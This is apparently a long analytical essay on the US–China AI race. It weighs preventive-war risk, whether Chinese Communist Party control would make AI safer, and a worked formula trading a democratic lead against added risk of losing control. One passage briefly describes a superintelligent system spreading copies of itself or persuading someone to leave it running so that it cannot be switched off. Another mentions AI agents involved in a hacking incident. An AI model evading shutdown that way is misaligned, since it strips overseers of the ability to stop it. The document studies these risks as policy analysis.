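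| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks hold the United States back. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. These numbers are one researcher's guesses. The attacks they cover range from hacking to nuclear strikes, and the milder kinds are much more likely.

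Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an attack would become more plausible if a rival could see that American AI was rapidly improving itself.

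Specialists disagree widely on the question. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Patell and Guest add that a country's beliefs may matter more than the facts, since it could attack to prevent an American advantage that was never technically possible. Leaving AI development to private companies might not reassure other countries. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power.

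The United States could promise not to use AI to destroy other states, as Aschenbrenner's offer to China would require. Patell and Guest explain that such a promise is hard to believe because breaking it might harm the United States a great deal today but very little once it was far stronger than everyone else, and a later president might have different aims. Still, a partly convincing promise might be enough to keep China from going to war if its government already doubted that superintelligence would bring dominance.

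Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks wars start mostly because governments misread each other, so the dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, which fast progress would shorten. But she assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, which they could not do in a secret race to superintelligence.

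### Doubts about decisive advantage

The dilemma would matter less if nobody could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to gaining one. Delaney notes that countries can keep their launch systems off any network hackers could reach, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable every missile might leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report a similar view from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are less confident, and suggest that AI might be able to find every mobile launcher.

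The size of the gap between countries matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. To get far ahead, a country would have to stop its rivals from stealing its models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the major labs are unlikely to have good enough security soon.

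Rapid self-improvement is the most plausible route to a decisive advantage, because it could open a large gap before rivals caught up. But it is also the route on which the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI, and a country gains no strategic advantage from a system it doesn't control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of this rules out a decisive advantage. But such an advantage is too uncertain to take for granted when deciding how much risk to run.

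### What supporters of a lead can reply

One answer is that controlling AI may take only modest effort, contrary to Tegmark's claim that AGI will arrive before we know how to control it and Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that fast progress leaves too little time. In a comment on Tegmark's essay, a reader called Noosphere89 argued that only one of many approaches has to work, and proposed training AI on large collections of examples of human values before it becomes capable enough to cheat. Tegmark replied that this plan contained no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't show that control will fail.

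The answer matters because Tegmark's conclusion depends on a high chance of losing control. The builder's nationality is irrelevant if every builder would lose control, but if only one in ten would, it still matters in the other nine cases. Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more likely than an AI catastrophe. Someone with that view could accept most of Tegmark's worries and still want democracies to lead.

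Even if superintelligence were easy to control, the danger of war would remain and might increase. The more reliably the United States could direct a superintelligent weapon, the more China would have to fear from it.

Supporters can also say that China will race whatever the United States does. This rejects the premise that restraint by one country makes restraint by the other more likely. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* explores how each country's fear of the other could make both speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is certain to. This leaves a gap in their case, because a government may think China very likely to race without being certain, and the benefit of holding back then shrinks.

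The case against racing keeps some force even if China races anyway, because a second racer adds a second chance of an accident and puts more pressure on the first. A government that expects China to race can also try to slow China down without speeding up itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat slowing competitors as part of racing, but chip controls don't take time away from American safety researchers, and could give them more. Their arguments therefore count much more strongly against accelerating American AI than against Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation.

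Aschenbrenner argues that racing need not sacrifice safety, because the United States could use part of a large lead to proceed more cautiously. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if China doesn't attack first, if it then accepts American terms or the United States can overthrow its government without unacceptable losses, and if the US government cares enough about safety to insist on it. They doubt that the Trump administration does.

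If Katzke and Futerman are right about war, a lead long enough to allow a pause is also the kind most likely to alarm a rival, and a less alarming lead would leave little time. But this holds only if the rival believes that the lead will be decisive and is willing to fight over it. On Delaney's numbers, the chance of a serious Chinese attack is about 42%, so Aschenbrenner's plan could work, but at a risk that few governments would knowingly accept.

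### Does the case for a lead need total dominance?

Leading in AI doesn't have to mean seeking a decisive advantage, and critics of racing largely agree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better AI could bring a country large benefits without such an advantage, but they don't call pursuing those benefits a race. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage. Their argument mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's *2028* essay, which describes a continuing contest.

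The weaker case can't justify as much risk. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepted a 10% chance of losing control because it considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. If a Chinese lead were only a tenth as bad, the expected harm from holding back would equal about a 4% chance of extinction, even counting the possibility that China loses control, and building would no longer be worth the 10% risk. AI too weak to dominate rivals might also be easier to control, so the 10% could fall as well. But nobody can consistently defend a dangerous advance by arguing that AI could bring world domination, then deny that it could when critics ask about preventive war.

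Amodei's original entente aims at military superiority, which makes it more vulnerable to this objection. Katzke and Futerman cite his phrase "eternal 1991" as the kind of language that would give China and Russia reason to fear for their survival.

There is also a middle possibility, in which AI gives one side a sweeping advantage but leaves the other's nuclear weapons intact. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the example of a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A lead in that kind of AI would be valuable, and a rival that could still retaliate would have less reason to start a war over it. The case for a democratic lead is probably strongest here. But much of what a country would need in this situation is defensive, such as secure networks and the ability to recover from an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing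 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend building that kind of resilience whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and without trying to win a race.

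## The case that a Chinese lead might be no worse

Supporters of an American lead usually take for granted that China's government would do worse things with powerful AI. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked readers of the online forum LessWrong whether anyone had written a justification for this assumption. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government.) Tomás B. is pessimistic about AI whoever builds it, but accepts for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of the country that built it.

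The question comes from a citizen of neither country, who wants to know what life would be like for a foreigner under each country's leadership. To that person, some familiar reasons for preferring America look weaker. Elections, courts and a free press give Americans some control over their government, but a Kenyan or a Brazilian has no vote in either country. These checks protect foreigners only when Americans choose to use them on foreigners' behalf. The repression in Xinjiang shows how the Party treats people it already rules, which is not quite the same as how it would treat everyone else.

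Hong Kong may be a better guide to how far foreign governments could trust a Chinese promise of non-interference. One reader replied that Beijing had promised the territory certain rights in its treaty with Britain, then cracked down on people who insisted on them.

Readers also disagreed about whether China or America would share the wealth from AI more widely. One expected the Party to spread the gains more evenly, because America's recent growth has mostly enriched people who were already rich. Another answered that China's leader, Xi Jinping, opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave some support to the second view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025). He said that some Chinese teachers and civil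 servants go unpaid for four or five months of the year, while money keeps going to defence and technology. A government this sparing with its own employees might not be generous to foreigners, though that doesn't show that an American government would be.

Another reply argued that hardly anyone gets to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is whether Chinese AGI follows American AGI by 6 to 12 months or by 3 to 6 months. Even someone who is sure that the Party would be worse has to ask how much those few months would change.

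### Would a party that clings to power keep better control of AI?

One argument for a Chinese lead starts from the thing critics most dislike about the Party. It relies on Shih's account of how the Party makes decisions, and has four steps:

1. The Party puts keeping its power ahead of everything else.
2. An AI system that the Party can't control would threaten that power.
3. The Party has people inside companies and government agencies who can shut things down.
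4. So it would stop a dangerous system sooner than a government that leaves AI to private companies.

If this is right, people who distrust the Chinese Communist Party because of its desire for power have more reason to trust it to prevent a loss of control over AI.

Shih's evidence for the first step is quite strong. He says the Party wants more than survival, and will accept deaths or a few years of slower growth rather than let banks or scientists become more independent. On AI, he cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who he says is in charge of the technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih contrasts this with America, where he thinks nearly every company is trying to reach AGI as soon as possible.

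The evidence for the third step is weaker. Shih is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can pull the plug, but he infers this from the fact that every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. He expects the Party to put similar people in every agency and business that uses AI.

Those teams exist mainly to censor. When Patel asked what would make them act, Shih gave the example of AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. A system that never mentioned Falun Gong but quietly copied itself onto other computers might not alarm the teams. Rendall and colleagues think it a fallacy to assume that people could simply switch off a superintelligent system, because it could spread copies of itself or persuade someone to leave it running. A person who can shut a system down is most useful while the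 system is still fairly weak, and only if that person recognises the danger.

The Party's desire for power could also make it less cautious. Shih says competition with the United States matters a great deal to Xi personally and "he wants to win". When DeepSeek became famous, big Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its model, and Xi met its founder. If leaders believed that falling behind America would threaten the Party, the same desire for power that is supposed to make them cautious would lead them to develop AI faster.

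Even if all four steps hold, the argument covers accidents but not misuse. It therefore gives a reason to prefer a Chinese lead only to people who think loss of control is much more likely, or much worse, than a dictatorship with obedient AI.

### Chips, jobs and money

If China's government were willing to slow AI down for other goals, it should have shown some sign already. People who see such signs point to its refusal of American chips, its protection of workers and its low investment.

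Nvidia's H200 chips are not the company's newest, but they are better for training AI than anything China makes. In 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell them to approved Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large imports.

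The refusal was partial. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the same generation in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Chinese companies wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

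Beijing's reported motive was to avoid depending on American technology, and its exceptions don't suggest fear of powerful AI. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. A government worried about dangerous new models would be more likely to restrict training.

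Still, by refusing the chips, Beijing gave up computing power now to be more independent later. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would probably have taken them.

The best-known court ruling concerns a worker named Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a technology company in Hangzhou. When AI took over his job, the company offered him a lower position and cut his pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month, then dismissed him when he refused. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) explains that an employer can end a contract after a "major change" in circumstances, such as a merger or relocation. The court ruled that replacing someone with AI is not such a change. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar decision about a worker who collected map data, reasoning that the company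 had chosen to adopt AI and could not make its employee bear the consequences.

Neither decision stopped a company from using AI. Zhou's case began as a dispute about how much compensation he should get, and the rulings make replacing workers more expensive but don't forbid it. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, also notes that China's leaders are pushing industries to adopt AI widely. Officials apparently worry enough about jobs to publicise such cases, which may slow the spread of AI a little. But a government can protect workers from layoffs and still let its companies build the most powerful model they can.

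Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that private investment in AI is 23 times higher in the United States than in China. It adds that the comparison probably understates China's total investment, since government-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

Private investment is also a poor guide to what large companies spend from their own revenue. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives figures from the rating agency Moody's. ByteDance plans capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about 132 billion yuan (roughly $19 billion) in the quarter to June. At that pace the four companies would spend nearly $150 billion in a year, compared with the $650 billion that the four biggest American spenders planned for 2026. Some of the Chinese spending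 will not be on AI, but the gap looks closer to four to one than to 23 to one.

Chinese spending is also growing fast. Tencent spent 176% more than in the same quarter a year earlier, and Baidu nearly tripled its spending. Moody's still expects America's advantage in computing capacity to widen, but the gap is poor evidence that China is holding back on purpose, because a country can invest less simply because it has less money and fewer chips.

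### Is China racing to AGI?

There is better evidence that Beijing has other priorities than that it is cautious. Chan's testimony that officials mainly want AI at work in factories, hospitals and schools fits what the government has announced. According to *Weekly Review 34/2026* from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes "embodied" AI (AI in robots and drones) as a national goal. The Hangzhou government says China also expects more than 90% adoption of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this broader competition with an American obsession with AGI.

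People in China already use AI heavily. BOFIT cites the head of China's National Data Administration, who said Chinese models handled about 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day in March 2026, over a thousand times the number at the start of 2024. Chinese models stayed behind American ones over the same period, so a country can spread AI through its economy without having the best model.

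Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

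Some evidence suggests that China may be racing toward AGI. Alibaba and DeepSeek aim to build it, although The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* calls that goal "a rare ambition" in China. Shih expects the government to spend heavily on AI and to help DeepSeek find chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow. And if the government had secretly decided to race, it would have good reason to keep talking about using AI in hospitals and factories.

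On balance, China seems to be competing hard in AI without making it a priority to reach AGI first. This weakens the case for American haste even if a Chinese lead would be terrible, because it makes that lead less likely. But Chinese policy could change quickly. Developing better factory robots and office agents also trains engineers and funds data centres, which China could use for AGI if Xi decided that it mattered more.

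It is hard to judge from any of this how China would behave if it were ahead. China is behind today, and to overtake the United States it would probably have to spend much more and move much faster. Its priorities would then have changed, so whatever restraint it shows now might not last. Its lead would probably also be narrow, with American companies rushing to catch up, which would leave little time for safety work. It might help if the state had merged the main Chinese projects into one, because they would no longer be racing each other.

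### When officials hide bad news

Leaders can stop a dangerous AI project only if someone tells them about the danger, and authoritarian governments have a poor record here. In 1986 the Soviet government publicly admitted the nuclear accident at Chernobyl only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness.

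An official whom the Party had placed in an AI company could face similar pressure. Reporting a problem would delay a project that powerful people wanted, and might mark the official as a troublemaker. The official could also be as easy to bribe as the people who vetted loans to China's semiconductor companies. Shih describes how bureaucrats and expert panels in the industry ministry were supposed to judge which companies deserved the loans. The authorities later arrested dozens of people there for approving bogus projects and taking a share of the money.

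Shih doesn't think China's top leaders are ignorant, however. He says they meet experts all the time, and that professors who lecture to the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, get real questions they can't prepare for. He even thinks Xi is probably better briefed than American leaders.

Shih thinks China's leaders overrule experts when their advice conflicts with the Party's interests. During the pandemic, he says, experts told the government that American mRNA vaccines were better than Chinese ones. The government believed them but sold only Chinese vaccines, because it wanted to protect its own drug companies. This is a serious problem for the argument that the Party's love of power would make it careful with AI, because the Party knew about a danger to the public and still put the interests of drug companies first.

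Xi has also moved many decisions into small groups that he leads. If he understood that an AI project was dangerous, he could probably stop it faster than an American president could. But nobody in these groups dares to argue with him, so no one would correct him if he misjudged the danger.

Secrecy would harm people outside China too. Someone replying to Tomás B. warned that the world would be less likely to learn about "warning shots", smaller failures that reveal a larger danger. A worried Chinese engineer might be able to alert superiors, but alerting the public would be much riskier. In America, several people have left OpenAI over its safety policies, and Google employees have protested against military work.

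Another reader objected that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are. That is a fair description of their research, but news of accidents does get out in the United States. When OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident this year, both OpenAI and METR, an outside group that tests AI, published reports on what happened, which Rendall and colleagues cite. Developers anywhere, including in China, could learn from these reports.

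### What lasting one-party rule could close off

If the Party kept control of its AI and became impossible to remove, life under it might be more comfortable than critics expect. Governments repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a party with nothing to fear might tolerate more criticism and protest. Superintelligent planners might avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign that led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. If AI also made everyone healthier and richer, the average person could be better off than today.

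Shih's account gives a reason to doubt that repression would ease. He says the Party protects its power even when its survival is not at stake, so making its survival certain might not change its behaviour. Dictatorships have rarely relaxed just because they felt secure. Even if repression did ease, people who were free to complain but could never change anything would have only part of what makes free speech valuable.

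The greater loss might be moral progress, because a permanent government could fix its leaders' moral views in place for everyone. Over the past few centuries many societies have ended slavery, given women the vote and begun to take animal suffering seriously, usually after long arguments with people in power. Nobody knows which of today's practices later generations will condemn. Some of the hardest questions, such as whether AI systems can suffer and what people would owe them if they could, have barely come up yet.

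How much this matters depends on how far ahead someone looks. For a Uyghur in Xinjiang today, the immediate threat is the police. Someone who cares equally about people thousands of years from now may think a merely comfortable future falls far short of what a freer society could eventually achieve. On that view, an American lead could be much better even if average welfare under the Party were fairly high.

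None of this is an argument against the Chinese people. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage and is a democracy, so the obstacle to political freedom on the mainland seems to be the system the Party has imposed. Shih says that many people who suffered in the Cultural Revolution, the violent political campaign of Mao's last decade, concluded that China needed to become freer, and that many of them now live in the United States. Xi suffered too, but he concluded that he should never be on the losing side.

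After Mao died, China's new leaders kept the language of socialism but allowed a much more capitalist economy. Shih says that Xi has no succession plan, so his death could lead to another change of direction, or to a crisis. AI that kept one leader or faction in power indefinitely would rule out such a change, and people in China would be the first affected.

The United States has a more reliable way to change course than China does. Another reply to Tomás B. criticized America's current leaders but still preferred an American lead, partly because voters will get a few chances to replace those leaders before anyone can settle the long-term future. This may be the best reason for a foreigner to prefer America, since it doesn't require American leaders to be wiser or kinder than Chinese ones. But it would no longer apply if whoever held office when powerful AI arrived could use the AI to stay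 in office.

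## What one advance in capability is worth: a calculation

Two people can agree that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one, and that haste is dangerous, yet disagree about whether a company should build its next model. Each is weighing a slightly better chance of leading against a slightly higher chance of disaster. The formula below helps show where they disagree, but its numbers are invented, so it can't settle whether a real advance is worth making.

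### The formula

It needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that a democracy's developers are in the lead when AI becomes powerful enough to shape the world's future.
- Δp is the amount by which one advance raises p.
- m is the chance that whoever leads loses control of its AI.
- u is the value of the outcome for the world if the leader keeps control. Loss of control has a value of 0.
- δ is the extra chance of loss of control that the advance causes through haste, whoever leads.

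The value of a lead, allowing for the chance of losing control, is W = (1 − m) × u. An advance is worth making if its gain is larger than its cost:

Gain = Δp × (W for a democracy − W for an authoritarian state)

Cost = δ × (p × u for a democracy + (1 − p) × u for an authoritarian state)

The part of the cost in parentheses is the average value of the future if nobody loses control, which an extra loss of control would destroy.

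Suppose u is 1 if a democracy leads and 0.4 if an authoritarian state does, and either would have a 20% chance of losing control. W is then 0.8 for the democracy and 0.32 for the authoritarian state, a gap of 0.48. If the advance raises the democracy's chance of leading from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 × 0.48, or 0.024.

The average value of the future if nobody loses control is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.88. Dividing 0.024 by 0.88 gives 0.027, so the advance stops paying once haste adds more than about 2.7 percentage points to the chance of losing control. (The exact limit is nearer 2.6, because the advance also makes it more likely that a disaster would destroy the better of the two futures.)

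A 20% chance of losing control is within the range that people in the field discuss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% for countries that race. It cites survey data in which between 38% and 51% of over 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

### Changing one number at a time

| Change to the first case | Gap in W | Gain | Added risk at which the advance stops paying |
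|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.024 | 2.7 points |
| m is 0.9 for both | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.34 points |
| Δp is 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.0048 | 0.55 points |
| u is 0.8 for the authoritarian state | 0.16 | 0.008 | 0.83 points |

Tegmark's argument is mostly about m. If any leader has a 90% chance of losing control, the leader's nationality matters only in the other 10% of cases, and an advance could justify at most about a third of a percentage point of added risk. Other critics of racing make arguments that hold at a lower m. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing itself raises the risk, so they mainly dispute δ. They also doubt that being first brings lasting power, and if it doesn't, the gap in W is smaller.

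People who think a Chinese lead might be no worse than a democratic one dispute the value of u for the authoritarian state. Raising that value from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the acceptable risk by more than two thirds, even though a democratic lead is still better.

Supporters of a democratic lead would often put that number lower. If Chinese dominance were as bad as extinction, u would be 0 and the limit would rise to 5 points. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction could make u negative, and at −0.5 the limit would be about 8.6 points. So even a very bleak view of the Party doesn't justify taking unlimited risk.

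Supporters may also think that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control. This added risk matters most to people who think fairly well of the Party's intentions. In the first case, doubling m for the authoritarian state to 0.4 raises the limit only from 2.7 points to 3.2, because the future that a Chinese accident would destroy has little value in that case. If u for the authoritarian state is 0.8, the same change doubles the limit, from 0.83 points to 1.7.

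A commenter in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* guessed that about two fifths of the harm from a Chinese win would come from a higher risk of AI takeover, and the rest from a worse future if no takeover happens. The commenter added that the effect of a Chinese win is hard to separate from the effect of a close race, because China is more likely to win when the race is close, and a close race is dangerous for everyone.

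The argument that the Party would control AI better than American companies also concerns m. If China never lost control, W for its lead would still be 0.4 in the first case, half the democracy's 0.8. But if u for China were 0.8, the two leads would be equally good.

### One small step

In the first case, an advance is worth making if it adds less than about 0.55 percentage points of risk for each point it adds to the democracy's chance of leading. Even an advance that barely affects who leads can therefore be worth making if it adds little enough risk.

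Nobody has measured δ for a particular model. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. Suppose that one extra year would cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 10%. Each month that dangerous AI arrived sooner would then add about 0.8 percentage points to the risk, and the advance in the first case would no longer be worthwhile if it brought dangerous AI forward by much more than three months.

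A single decision may change the date by far less. In November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. On the assumption above, that avoids less than a tenth of a point of risk. But the delay probably also has very little effect on America's lead.

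An industry-wide rule could do more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If a year is worth 10 points, four months is worth about 3.5, so the rule would be worth having unless it cut the democracy's chance of leading by more than about 6 points.

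Suppose instead that every American developer quit altogether, and that this would cut the democracy's chance of leading from 80% to 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, continuing would be better than quitting even if it added 33 percentage points to the chance of losing control. So someone can think that quitting would be terrible and still oppose the next advance.

Amodei (2026) takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wants the industry to slow down. Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates how long it will take to make AI safe. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research now while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible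 without losing to China.

The gain is also limited for a country that is already likely to lead. In the first case, even an advance that made a democratic lead certain would add only 20 points to p, which would not be worth an extra 10 points of risk.

### Differences between companies

The same formula can compare two companies in one democracy. If the outcome is worth 1 when either company keeps control, and their chances of losing control are 10% and 30%, W is 0.9 for the more careful company and 0.7 for the other. That gap of 0.2 is less than half the gap between the countries in the first case, but larger than their gap of 0.16 when u for the authoritarian state is 0.8.

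Which company makes an advance can therefore matter as much as which country does. Suppose a less careful American company improves its model and its chance of leading rises by 6 points, with 1 point taken from China and 5 from a more careful American rival. The first change is a gain of 0.0038 and the second a loss of 0.01. The world is worse off, even before counting any danger from haste, although America is more likely to lead.

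This is plausible when American companies are close in capability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter there, RogerDearnaley, used a similar comparison to defend Anthropic's decision not to stop on its own. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks moving quickly has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's.

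The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but every company has a motive to believe it is more careful than its rivals. If two rivals both believed this, each could justify speeding up, and at least one would be wrong. Evidence beyond the formula is needed to establish how safely companies build AI and how much governments affect that.

Amodei also objects to treating the risk as fixed. He thinks a careful company can lower m for everyone by publishing safety methods and by attracting researchers and customers, which pushes competitors to match it. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices made the difference. If this effect were larger than the danger from haste, δ would be negative and the advance would make the world safer. But Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the field, so both effects have to be weighed.

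### A few months more or less

The formula treats leadership as a choice between America and China, but a single advance seldom decides which country leads. If an American company builds AGI, Chinese companies will probably follow. A reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* pointed out that the advance changes how soon they follow.

An extra month of lead may be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Suppose developers need six months to make a powerful system safe, as Aschenbrenner suggests they might. Extending a lead from three months to four would not give them enough time, but extending it from five to six would. Epoch AI finds that the gap between American and Chinese models has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, so it is hard to know in advance which month will matter.

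To allow for this, p could stand for the chance that the democracy's lead is long enough to matter. The alternative is then a world in which both countries have powerful AI, which may be better than one that China dominates. If the alternative is worth 0.7 instead of 0.4, the advance in the first case stops being worthwhile once it adds about 1.3 points of risk, roughly half the original limit.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because an American advance also gives China better models to distill and research to steal. If an advance brings American models forward by three months and Chinese models by two, America's lead grows by one month, but everyone has at least two months less to prepare. The chip controls and limits on distillation that Anthropic wants could widen the gap without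 reducing the time to prepare.

If both countries build powerful AI, either could lose control of it, but the formula includes only the leader's risk. If each country has an independent 20% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 36%, whichever finishes first. A lead would reduce this danger only if the leader used it to make its own AI safer, or to help or stop the other country.

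### Benefits, war and other countries

Speed has benefits that the formula leaves out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only people who are already alive.

About 60 million people die each year, or around 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, getting it a year earlier might justify adding about 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction, counting only people now alive. Getting it a month earlier would justify only about 0.06 points. The case for accepting added risk is much weaker if future generations matter too, since extinction would prevent them from ever living. The benefit also doesn't depend on which country builds the AI,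 so it is a reason for speed in general and not for an American lead.

The risk of war would count against the gain from leading. If a great war halved the value of the future, adding one percentage point to the chance of war would do as much harm, in the first case, as adding 0.4 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Katzke and Futerman would expect the danger of war to grow with the advantage expected from AI, so a larger gain from leading might come with greater expected harm from war. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a race could end without a decisive advantage for anyone. Both countries might then have stronger weapons and face a standoff like the Cold War.

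Other countries matter because the gain depends on whose chance of leading falls. If an American advance mostly reduced the chance that another democracy would lead, the gap in W might be close to zero. Roussel and colleagues defend modeling only two countries because so much of the necessary computing power and talent is concentrated in a few places. That simplification is reasonable for deciding who might lead, but an accident or a war would still harm other countries.

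Mateusz warns that a bet that looks good in isolation can become a bad one once other countries react. If an American advance made China spend more and test less, that would reduce Δp and increase δ.

Roussel and colleagues build such responses into their model. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make development as safe as possible. Each chooses what serves its own interests, given what it expects the other to do. Both pause if loss of control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, but both race if they fear it too little. The temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level.

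Between these extremes, both countries may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. An advance that broke such a pause could add far more risk than the new model itself poses. Or the leader may pause while the country behind races on because it sees a chance to overtake. Holding back might then just help a rival that was going to race anyway.

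## Whether a lead lasts and is spent on caution

A lead over China makes AI safer only if the lead lasts and the leader uses some of it to slow down. Supporters of an American lead often assume that both conditions will be met.

### Does an American advance widen the gap?

Independent estimates of America's lead are similar. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, and CAISI estimated about eight this spring. Anthropic says only that American models are "at least several months" ahead. Such estimates depend mostly on models that outsiders can test, so they may miss the strongest systems, which companies sometimes don't release.

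American companies have released many record-setting models since 2023, which have kept the United States ahead but haven't clearly widened its lead. This spring's estimate of the lead is close to the average for the whole period. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier. Several Chinese companies are now within about a year of the leaders.

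One likely reason is that an advance also helps rivals, most directly through distillation. Anthropic says Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers in bulk, and a stronger model gives them better answers to copy. Anthropic wants penalties for this, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but some of its evidence comes from China. It cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" Chinese labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation saves the labs from building their own data pipelines. Chinese researchers can also use American models to help with their own AI research.

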